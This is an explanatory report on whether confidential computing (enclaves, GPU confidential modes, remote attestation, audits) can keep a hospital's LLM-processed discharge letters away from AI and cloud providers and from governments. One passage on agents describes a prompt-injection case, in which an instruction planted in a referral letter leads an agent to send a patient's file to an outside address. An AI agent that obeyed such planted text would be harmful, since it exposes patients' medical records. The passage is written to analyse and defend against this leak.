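# Can confidential computing keep AI deployments on sensitive data out of provider and state reach?

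## The parties, the data and the argument to be tested

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for keeping data secret from the owner of the computer that processes it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, defines it as protecting data while a computer is working on it, by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". For AI, it is meant to let a customer send secret material to a model on somebody else's machines without the owner of those machines seeing the question or the answer.

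Suppose a hospital in the European Union wants a language model to summarize its patients' discharge letters. A US company built the model and sells access to it, running it on machines in Frankfurt that it rents from a US cloud company. Every letter contains a name and a diagnosis, and must leave the hospital to be summarized. Can the hospital truthfully tell its patients that neither US company can read the letters, and that no government can obtain them through those companies?

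### Who owns what, and who should not see it

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties involved in running a model. The data owner, here the hospital, supplies the input and receives the output. The model owner built the model, and the operator (the paper's term is "service provider") runs the hardware. The provider, meaning the company that sells the AI service, can be either the model owner or the operator. In this example it is the AI company. If the hospital had bought the same model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company would be both provider and operator.

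The hospital wants to hide the letters and summaries from both companies. The AI company wants to hide the model's architecture and weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does) from the hospital and the cloud company, because anyone with a copy of both has a copy of the product. The cloud company wants to host all this and be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the letters, the summaries or the model.

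Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the data secret and keeping the model secret as independent goals. A system can protect the model's weights from the cloud company and still let the AI company read all the data. So a reader can't tell from the word "confidential" on a product page whose secrets the product protects, or from whom.

The fourth party is the chip maker. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a data owner must trust at least two others: whoever is responsible for the code that handles the data, and the hardware manufacturer. In Frankfurt the chips would probably come from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all US companies. The code would come from the AI company, one of the two companies the hospital is trying to keep out.

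### Data at rest, in transit and in use

A discharge letter passes through three states as it is summarised. It is at rest when stored on a disk, either in the hospital's archive or in a cache that the AI company keeps to speed up repeated requests. It is in transit while it crosses the network to Frankfurt, and in use while a processor is working on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is now routine, and Microsoft does both on its Azure cloud. Data in use is harder to encrypt because of what a language model does with it.

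The software splits the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies those numbers by the model's weights, layer by layer, to predict the next token of the summary, then appends that token and repeats the process. Ordinary encryption doesn't preserve arithmetic, so multiplying an encrypted diagnosis by a weight yields noise. The computation therefore needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. While the model works on a letter, the letter and the half-written summary are readable in the memory of a machine in Frankfurt. On a conventional machine, whoever controls the operating system can copy them.

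*Confidential computing*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes this exposure as a remaining risk of cloud processing. It links the growing interest in it to organizations that have moved their work out of their own data centers and lost direct control of their data. Zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request, does not prevent this exposure, because it concerns what stays on disk afterwards and the letter must still be readable in memory first.

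Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is not yet practical for large models. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) found working systems for models of up to 8 billion parameters, with a slowdown of roughly ten thousand times. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), evaluating a 128-token input took 366 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor. The newest system, Bel-0, is much faster. The company Belfort released this 8-billion-parameter model, which runs on eight Nvidia B200 processors, on November 30, 2026 (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). But according to Belfort's *Current limitations*, it runs at 1.7 tokens a second, serves one user at a time, accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens (too short for most discharge letters), and is far weaker than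 frontier models. For now, a hospital that wants to use a large model has to let some machine process the letters unencrypted, and confidential computing is an attempt to choose which machine does so.

### Enclave, attestation, key

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated region of a computer whose memory should be unreadable to the machine's operator. It can hold one program or a whole virtual machine. The larger kind is called a confidential virtual machine, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two technologies for building one. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or change the data in the enclave, or change its code. Unauthorized parties may include other programs on the machine, the operating system, the administrators, the owner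 of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

Remote attestation gives a distant party a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software the machine loaded into an enclave. The hospital cannot inspect the data center in person, and a company's word about its own software is not always reliable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that organizations quite often claim to be running one program while others suspect them of running a different one. With attestation, the hospital can check, before it sends any letters, whether the software in Frankfurt matches a version it has approved.

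A customer-managed key is an encryption key whose use the customer controls. The cloud company may still store the key in a key service that it runs, under rules that the hospital sets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one such rule, under which the key service permits decryption only when attestation confirms that the request comes from inside an enclave. In other designs, the customer keeps the key. Confer, a chatbot project by Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*.

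### Who might want to read the letters

The hospital has at least five kinds of unwelcome reader to consider, and a defense that stops one may do nothing against another.

The mildest case is a curious employee, such as a technician at the cloud company who looks up a neighbor's diagnosis. The technician acts alone, uses the tools that come with the job and would rather not leave traces. Ordinary access rules and audit logs already deter much of this. An enclave is supposed to go further by ensuring that the technician's tools return nothing readable.

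An intruder with administrator rights is not deterred by rules and may be able to erase the logs. The intruder controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones, but usually works remotely and cannot touch the hardware. The Consortium includes attacks through the host's software and firmware among those that confidential computing should withstand.

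The provider may also decide as a company to read the letters, perhaps to train a model, to investigate a customer, or because new owners have rewritten the terms. A company has powers that no single employee has. The AI company writes the code that runs in the enclave and can ship a new version. The cloud company runs the key service and controls physical access to the building.

A state with a court order needs no technical skill, because it can compel someone who has it. There are two kinds of order. A disclosure order requires the recipient to hand over data it holds or controls. A modification order requires a company to change its product or service so that data becomes readable. The letters are still under US jurisdiction even though the machines are in Frankfurt, because the US CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that a US company controls, wherever the company stores it. Germany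 also has jurisdiction over the machines.

A state acting covertly can, without asking anyone's permission, recruit the technician, do the intruder's work with a larger budget, or tamper with a chip before the cloud company installs it. The cost of an attack matters less to such a state than to almost anyone else. The Consortium says it aims to reduce the platform owner's access until attacking by that route is no longer "economically or logically viable", but it acknowledges that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh those costs differently, and that there is no "absolute security". Its threat model generally excludes long, invasive physical attacks on the hardware and tampering during chip manufacture. It also excludes attacks on availability, so it doesn't cover an operator switching an enclave off.

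Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* also states a limited aim, which is to reduce the need to trust the cloud provider's operators, or to remove their ability to access code and data during execution. Reducing the need for trust is a much weaker aim than putting data beyond a government's reach.

### The argument

Products built around the stronger idea have nonetheless arrived. Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant, on May 13, 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* treats the announcement as the moment when "Sealed Mode", Theodore Christakis's term for a chatbot whose provider cannot read the conversations, turned from a research aspiration into a mass-market product. For the hospital, the case for relying on such a design would run as follows:

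1. The operator cannot read data inside an enclave.
2. The customer can check what code runs there.
3. Only the customer can cause decryption.
4. All this holds even against someone who has the hardware in hand.
5. Nobody can make a provider disclose data that the provider cannot read.
6. Nobody can make the provider alter the system so that it can read the data.
7. The provider's safety monitoring does not reopen access.

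Therefore the deployment is out of reach of the AI provider, the cloud operator and any government able to compel them.

If all seven premises are true, the conclusion seems to follow. It does not cover the hospital, which can read its own letters and which a court in its own country can order to produce them. Premises 1 to 4, which concern the machines, all depend on the competence and honesty of the chip maker, which is not in the list.

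Premise 1 rules out access by the cloud company but not by the AI company, whose program runs inside the enclave and has to read the letters to summarize them. A few lines of code in that program could copy each letter to an outside log, exposing them all without breaking any hardware protection, so the argument also needs premise 2. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly note that where the data owner cannot audit the software, the system may still process the data confidentially, but the data owner has to take the model owner's word that it does.

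Premise 3 rules out bypassing the enclave. The letters arrive encrypted, and anyone else who can obtain the key, or have the key service use it for them, can decrypt a copy on any machine. Premise 4 is there because the cloud company owns the racks and its technicians can open them.

The step from "cannot read" to "cannot be compelled" is a legal one. Premise 5 seems almost true by definition, but it depends on what a legal system counts as control over data. Premise 6 is more open to doubt because software changes constantly, and the next update could give a provider access it lacks today. Premise 7 depends on how AI companies monitor their models for dangerous uses. If that monitoring sends some conversations to human reviewers, the provider has access to those conversations.

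How much each premise matters depends on which reader the hospital fears, so the argument could succeed against one adversary and fail against another. If the hospital fears only the curious technician, it can probably do without the legal premises, and perhaps without premise 4. Against a court order, it needs premises 5 and 6, and also the technical premises, because a company that can read the letters can hand them over. Against a covert state, the legal premises are nearly irrelevant, and the argument depends mostly on premise 4 and on the chip maker.

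This report tests each premise separately, in the order listed, because they require different kinds of evidence. It uses technical documentation for isolation and attestation, the operating rules of key services for decryption, published attacks for physical possession, statutes and court decisions for compulsion, and the providers' own policies for monitoring.

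## What an enclave hides while a model runs

According to premise 1, the operator cannot read data inside an enclave. For a language model, the enclave has to span two chips, because a discharge letter first reaches an ordinary processor (CPU), which passes nearly all of the arithmetic to a graphics processor (GPU). CPU enclaves came first, and Nvidia later introduced the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode in its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200). The newer Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300) also has this mode.

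### The route of one letter

The hospital's computer encrypts the letter before sending it. With an ordinary web service, the encrypted connection often ends at a gateway server, and whoever runs the gateway can read everything. Here the connection has to end inside the enclave, so that only a key held there can decrypt the letter and the cloud company's network and host operating system carry only ciphertext. The hospital uses remote attestation to check that the key belongs to the enclave.

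Inside the confidential virtual machine (VM), the serving software decrypts the letter and splits it into tokens. The letter is now readable, but only in the VM's private memory, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the processor gives each VM its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor can still start and stop the VM, but it never holds the key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older plain SEV because plain SEV offers less protection against a host that tampers with the memory instead of reading it.

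The tokens then have to reach the GPU, which cannot read the VM's private memory. The GPU driver inside the VM encrypts the tokens again and puts them in a shared stretch of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The GPU copies the ciphertext across PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, and decrypts it on arrival. The driver and the GPU set up the keys when the VM started. They also change one input to the encryption with every message, so the host cannot record a message and replay it later.

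On the GPU, the letter sits in a protected region of memory while the model works on it. This region is almost certainly unencrypted, with a hardware firewall blocking access, as *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports. Gu and colleagues also describe the data in GPU memory as unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the region is encrypted, but that study measured speed and did not audit security. The difference should matter only against someone able to open up the chip, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks that sophisticated.

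The firewall also has to close the routes by which data center staff normally manage a GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode disables the debugging port and the performance counters, and leaves the remote management controller with little more than health readings. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall on an H100 by running a program on the host that tried to read the GPU's whole range of control registers, about four million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia does not publicly document what those registers do.

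A larger gap is that outsiders haven't been able to fully check the path between the VM and the GPU. Prompts and answers travel along it through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, whose central parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA calling standard encryption functions with the expected keys, but still rated the path's security as unknown. For this path, which matters most to the hospital, premise 1 rests on Nvidia's assurances and some indirect evidence.

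The summary returns the same way. The GPU encrypts each new token and places it in the bounce buffer. The VM decrypts it, adds it to the summary and encrypts the result for the hospital. The two chips therefore have to use the encrypted link for every token.

### When the model needs several GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the serving software splits the weights across several. These GPUs exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Those results are computed from the letter, so the connections need protection too.

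On Hopper, the links between GPUs get very little protection. In Nvidia's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, a single confidential VM receives all eight GPUs in a machine and the four switches that connect them. No other customer shares the links, but the traffic on them is unencrypted for speed. The cloud company owns the links and switches, and Gu and colleagues note that an adversary who can intercept traffic there may be able to observe or alter it.

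Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs and lets the operator divide one machine among several customers, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang tried this on a B300 machine with two confidential VMs running side by side, and found that only a VM's own GPUs were visible from inside it. However, the program that sets up the groups and routes the traffic runs on the host, and the customer cannot verify it. Encryption should make misrouted traffic useless to whoever receives it, but Yin and Wang still count the program as a dependency on the operator that a single-GPU deployment does not have.

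Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a full rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A hospital comparing offers should therefore ask which generation of GPU it would use, and how many GPUs at once.

### An ordinary accelerator behind a trusted loader

Some AI accelerators do not fully support confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a companion to the company's paper with Pattern Labs, sketches a way to use them anyway. A small program called the loader runs in a separate VM and controls the accelerator. It decrypts incoming data, sends it to the accelerator, starts the computation and encrypts the results. Most of the inference server runs outside this VM and handles only ciphertext, so Anthropic's engineers can change it often without putting the data at risk.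 The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, and the signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code.

The letter is readable in two places in this design. An API server decrypts it, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again before it reaches the loader. Anthropic calls the security of that server equally important but does not describe it.

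The design also has a hardware weakness. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, so for now Anthropic relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Premise 1 therefore fails here, and the hospital would have to trust the cloud company. Anthropic presents the design as early research, not as a product.

The two approaches differ in their trusted base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold:

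| Component | GPU with its own confidential mode | Ordinary accelerator behind a loader |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted |
| Accelerator | Trusted, including the maker's signed firmware | Trusted, but may be unable to prove its own state |
| Hypervisor | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Data center's physical security | Needed against sophisticated attacks | Needed against simpler attacks too |
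| Operating system and drivers inside the VM | Trusted | Trusted, in the loader's VM |
| Serving software | Trusted, because it runs inside the VM | Mostly not trusted |
| Other parts | On a shared B300 machine, the host's routing program | API server, key server and build system |

The loader design does better on serving software, which helps even when the GPU has a confidential mode. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, counted 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, a popular serving program, and 2.4 million in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In the usual confidential deployment, all of this code runs inside the enclave, where it can read every letter. They used a known flaw to take control of an older version of vLLM and made one user's name appear in another user's answer. Putting the whole program in an enclave would not have helped, because the enclave would have held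 both users' data.

The paper's own system, GIFT-CC, combines the two approaches. A monitor of about 5,600 lines of code runs in an enclave and controls a confidential GPU, while vLLM runs outside the enclave and handles only ciphertext. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens, so no API server has to read it. The system reduced throughput (the number of tokens a machine produces per second) by at most 10.7%.

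### What the protection costs

Published estimates of how much throughput a machine loses when it runs a model in an enclave range from none to more than half. Most of the spread comes from large differences in the studies' design.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs with and without enclaves and compared the results with an H100's. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 with 1 to 64 requests at a time. Asad and Grunseid used one machine with eight B200s and changed only the confidential settings between paired runs. Yin and Wang measured a B300, mostly with single runs, because they had the hardware for a limited time. Nvidia published its own B300 results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

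| Source | Model and hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B on one Intel CPU, TDX | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 on an H100 | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3 8B on a B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5 72B on a B200, patched software | About 0% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
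| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) on eight B200s, patched software | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | Four models of 26–35B on a B300, default settings | 13–28% |
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5 397B on B300 hardware | 1–7.5% |

Several of these authors have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Nvidia makes the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala, which offers confidential cloud services. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table shows a loss greater than 2% in 12 of 14 settings.

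Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the chips. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the CPU gave the GPU a piece of work. When vLLM ran a 9-billion-parameter model, this happened about 185 times for each round of new tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5.

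The overhead therefore usually shrinks as models grow. A bigger model does more arithmetic per round, but the number of handovers rises much more slowly. If a round took 45 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds would add only 5%. Handling more requests at once, or longer ones, has a similar effect. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on the older generation in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. The loss was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

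Model size explains only part of the difference between the 8-billion and 72-billion rows in the table, because the smaller Qwen model ran on standard software and the larger one on a patched version. Serving programs normally save time by copying finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones. Confidential mode makes the program wait for each copy. The patch moves the waiting to a separate thread, and on a single GPU it removes nearly all of the penalty. A provider that reports a loss of a third may not have installed the patch.

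In several situations, a bigger model or a newer chip does not help:

- **Splitting the model across GPUs.** Encrypting NVLink traffic takes 10–18% of the link's bandwidth, and a larger model may need more of that traffic. In one arrangement that Asad and Grunseid tested, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A different way of dividing the work, tested on another model, reversed the trend.
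- **Faster GPUs.** They shorten the arithmetic but not the handovers. The same software and workload lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26% on a B300, according to Yin and Wang.
- **Moving stored data back to the GPU.** When the system had to reload saved working data for a returning user, Yin and Wang found that the wait for the first token more than doubled.
- **Splitting the work across CPUs.** Chrapek and colleagues saw TDX overhead rise to 12–24% when a model ran on two processors instead of one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was too large for one, and it could not keep up with human reading speed.

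The hospital's workload is not ideal either, because summarizing means long inputs and short outputs. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens in response to a 1,024-token prompt, and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. If its model needs several GPUs, the hospital should perhaps expect a loss nearer the top of that range. That is still far smaller than the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, and lost performance is no longer a good reason to run the hospital's model without an enclave.

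### What stays outside

Even a perfect enclave hides only what is inside it. The AI company still has to know which customer is calling, at least to reject strangers and send bills, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. Its records might show that the hospital's account sent a 900-token letter at 3:12 a.m. and received 150 tokens back. If each department has its own account, the records would also show how busy the oncology ward was. This may be tolerable for a hospital, but such records reveal more when the account belongs to one person.

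The cloud company can collect similar information without any billing records. Encryption hides what a message says but not when it was sent, and usually not how long it is. The same applies inside the machine. Gu and colleagues found that one channel between the CPU and the GPU encrypted the contents of commands but left most of their metadata exposed, so the host could follow which operations were under way. On another channel, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. They reported these leaks to Nvidia. The leaks reveal activity, not the text being processed. Whether an attacker can get further is covered in the discussion of published attacks on enclaves.

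Cluster administrators pose a more serious risk. Cloud companies and their customers commonly manage large groups of machines with Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and repairs software across them. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator with full privileges can open a session inside a confidential VM and act there as its most powerful user. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is reading from inside the VM. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that even infrastructure administrators with full system privileges cannot access data inside the enclave. That may be true of reading memory from the host, but it holds against a Kubernetes administrator only if the deployment also blocks this kind of management access.

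Schambach and colleagues propose to close this gap by giving decryption keys only to the approved application, rather than to the whole VM, and by disabling functions that copy out a program's memory. They measured no meaningful slowdown beyond that of the confidential VM. The problem therefore looks fixable, but customers can't assume that a provider has fixed it.

Stored documents need separate protection. TDX encrypts a VM's memory but not its disk, and Chrapek and colleagues note that users have to set up disk encryption themselves. The hospital may also want the model to consult earlier records, which the software would fetch from a database and add to the prompt. If that database runs on an ordinary server, its operator can read the records there, even if the enclave protects the copies in the prompt. Chrapek and colleagues put the whole system, including the database, inside enclaves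 with about 7% overhead, so there is no technical need to leave the database outside.

### How records could leave an intact enclave

Suppose the hospital now uses the model for more than summaries. It turns the model into an agent, a system that can use other software, and lets it check each patient's medicines against an online database of drug interactions. The database needs only the drug names, but the model writes its query in ordinary language and includes the patient's name, age and diagnosis because they seem relevant.

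The software in the enclave encrypts the query for the database company's server and sends it, so the cloud company sees only ciphertext. The database company then decrypts the query and may keep it in a log for a year. Even though the memory encryption and GPU firewall are working and the enclave is running the approved code, another company can now read the patient's diagnosis. A court can order that company to hand it over.

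The recipient could even be the AI company. Providers often supply tools such as web search with their models, and if the search service runs on the provider's ordinary servers, the provider can read every query. The hospital would then be sending parts of its letters to the company the enclave was supposed to exclude.

An outsider could also cause such a leak on purpose. Models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they process. A referral letter from another clinic might contain an instruction to send the patient's file to some address. If the agent follows it and has permission to send messages, the enclave will encrypt the file and deliver it.

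None of this breaks the isolation that premise 1 describes. Allen and colleagues define a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. A program that lets a model decide what to send, and to whom, can do what it is told and still disclose the hospital's records. Allen and colleagues also argue that safeguards inside the model will not be enough once agents have access to infrastructure, and that the surrounding system needs its own defenses.

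As one defense for its loader, Anthropic is considering a limit on how much data can leave a server that holds readable model weights. This makes sense for weights, because a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a discharge letter of a few kilobytes would fit within almost any limit. The hospital would do better with a short list of approved destinations and a filter that removes names from outgoing queries, both enforced by code that runs inside the enclave and that the hospital can check.

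## What remote attestation proves about the running code

Premise 2 is that the customer can check what code runs in the enclave. Remote attestation can show the hospital which program is running there, but the hospital needs other evidence to learn whether that program is safe. AI companies differ widely in how much of that evidence they publish.

### From the chip to an encrypted connection

Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp users, is a useful example because Meta has documented each step. Meta built it on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs and aims to keep the messages secret even from itself. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), attestation begins when a confidential VM starts. A security processor inside the AMD chip computes a hash, called the measurement, of the memory that holds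 the VM's initial software: the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's start-up options and a small temporary file system.

The rest of the software is verified through a chain of checks. The temporary file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before continuing. The main file system contains a program that checks the application, the model and other files before loading them, and lists them in the attestation. An outsider can trust the last layer only if every earlier layer did its checks correctly.

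The security processor then signs a report that contains the measurement. It derives the signing key from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. Customers can't recognize an individual chip's key, so AMD certifies it with an intermediate key, which is certified by AMD's root key. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root key and the minimum firmware version numbers it should accept built in.

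Small mistakes at this stage can be serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of Private Processing before its launch. The app took the firmware version from the report, where compromised firmware could falsify it, instead of from AMD's certificate. Meta fixed this.

Next, the app compares the measurement with a list of approved values. Meta records these values in a log maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the app rejects any enclave whose measurement is not in the log. The hospital could rely on a similar log or keep its own list.

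The report also has to be tied to the hospital's connection. Otherwise an impostor could forward a report from a genuine enclave and supply its own encryption key. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new key pair, keeps the private key, and has the chip include a hash of the public key in the signed report. The report also covers a random number that the hospital has just sent, which shows that the report is new. The hospital can then encrypt its data so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

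Private Processing originally lacked the random number, so an attacker who had once extracted an enclave's keys could have saved the enclave's attestation report and kept presenting it from a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this before launch as well.

### Tying the GPU to the CPU

The GPU has its own root of trust and signs its own report. In Meta's design, the confidential VM checks that report against Nvidia's reference values at startup and shuts down if they differ. The user's phone verifies only the AMD report and relies on the approved software in the VM to check the GPU.

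This works only if the approved software checks the GPU. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that Trail of Bits at first found no security checks on the Nvidia GPUs. A phone would have received a valid AMD report from a VM that had never checked the GPU doing most of the computation.

*OpenPcc* (2026), an academic paper, combines the two reports instead. Its prototype runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an H100. Software in the VM collects both reports and sends them to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, which returns one signed statement covering both chips. The client checks Intel's signature, then the state of the two chips, and finally whether the enclave's public key matches the hash in the statement. Attestation added little delay, because the statement took about two seconds to obtain but can be reused for five minutes, and the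 client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds.

The prototype's rules are looser than a hospital should accept. Its client allows processors whose firmware Intel considers out of date. According to the paper, the measurements cover the kernel and the application, but the only measurement it lists among the prototype's checks is a digest of the VM's firmware.

### Four claims in one green tick

If the hospital's computer accepts an attestation, the staff may conclude that the letters are safe. That conclusion combines four claims:

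- The hardware is genuine.
- This binary (the file of instructions that the processor runs) is running on it.
- This binary was made from this source code.
- This source code does not leak the letters.

The chip's signature is good evidence that the hardware is genuine, unless someone has forged it with a stolen key, which published attacks on enclaves have shown is possible. It doesn't show who owns the chip or where it is. According to heise online, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation was not tied to Meta's own processors, so an attacker could have used an AMD chip compromised elsewhere. Meta now lists its authorized machines in the log. A hospital that wants its letters to stay in Frankfurt would also need evidence of the chip's location.

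Attestation also supports the claim about the running binary, but only for the parts the hardware measures. Private Processing loaded some settings after the measurement. Trail of Bits found that a malicious Meta employee could have used them to make the approved software load extra code and copy out messages, while the attestation still looked valid. The auditors also found that a hostile operator could have gained access to the VM's memory by falsifying the hardware description that the hypervisor gives the VM at start-up. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the hardware description.

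The measurement is also taken at start-up. Shi and colleagues used a known flaw to take control of vLLM while it was already running, so its measurement at launch would have been correct.

Attestation reports a hash of the binary, the file a compiler produces from source code. The hash alone does not show which source code was compiled. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different binaries, for instance because the compiler records the time, and any difference changes the hash. A reproducible build eliminates these variations, so anyone can compile the published source and check whether the result has the hash that the enclave reports.

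Someone still has to read the source code and judge what it does, since even approved code can send data out, as with the agent's query to the drug database. If a WhatsApp user has web search switched on, the model in Private Processing can write a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. The enclave sends that query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta discloses this, doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user each query, and allows at most five queries of 100 characters per prompt. But 500 characters is enough for a name and a diagnosis, and the attestation would still be valid if the model sent them.

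### Logs and audits

A release log is a list of the hashes of all approved versions. If clients reject any version not on the list, a provider can't secretly give one customer a special version, because its hash would have to be in the log, where others could find it. Apple promised such a log in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices would send data only to machines that prove they are "running publicly listed software".

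Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) similarly requires that tampering either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Meta's log is weaker than logs that link their entries mathematically, which let outsiders detect if anyone removes or changes an entry. Meta's white paper describes its log as "a simple log maintained by a third party", so users depend on that third party, Cloudflare, to keep it honestly.

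A log also doesn't prevent a bad release. It preserves the hash, and somebody then has to obtain the binary and find the problem.

Audits are the main evidence that code does not leak, and the WhatsApp audit shows how useful they can be. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, from 12 weeks of work. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons. The auditors thought the flaws lay in the implementation, not in the idea of enclaves, and that other companies would probably repeat them.

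An audit covers one version of a system, is limited in time, and often leaves things out. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 person-days of work and 11 findings, none rated above medium. The review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform. The consultants only lightly reviewed the more than 370 other services that the system could contact, and they relied on Google's statement that just three programs handle raw user data.

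### What outsiders can inspect

Since June 2026, Private Cloud Compute has had two versions. The original runs on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a second on Google Cloud, with Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors using TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The table compares these systems with Meta's and the academic prototype.

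| Design | What outsiders can obtain | Can they rebuild it from source? | Who verifies the hardware's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Apple chips | Images of every production build | No, only part of the source is public | The user's device |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | All binaries, as promised in June 2026 | Partly: the host software is open source | The user's device |
| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes of the binaries | No | Google |
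| Meta Private Processing | Binaries, for researchers Meta considers eligible | Not fully | The user's WhatsApp app |
| *OpenPcc* prototype | Source and binaries, according to the paper | Yes, according to the paper | Intel, whose signature the client checks |

*OpenPcc* criticizes the company designs because nobody outside can rebuild the running software and compare it. With Apple's images, a researcher can confirm what is running but cannot reproduce it. For Google's system, the paper found neither binaries nor source. This difference matters because a skilled researcher can take a binary apart and may find a hidden leak, though slowly, while a researcher with only a hash can tell that something changed but not what.

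Apple has responded to such criticism by giving researchers more to inspect. It published a security guide and a virtual research lab, as SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported. For the Google Cloud version, it also promised access to live machines in a research mode. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Apple and Google developed the host software as open source so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple also commissions audits, but these provide evidence about its procedures, not about what the code does. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examines the company's assertions about its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute.

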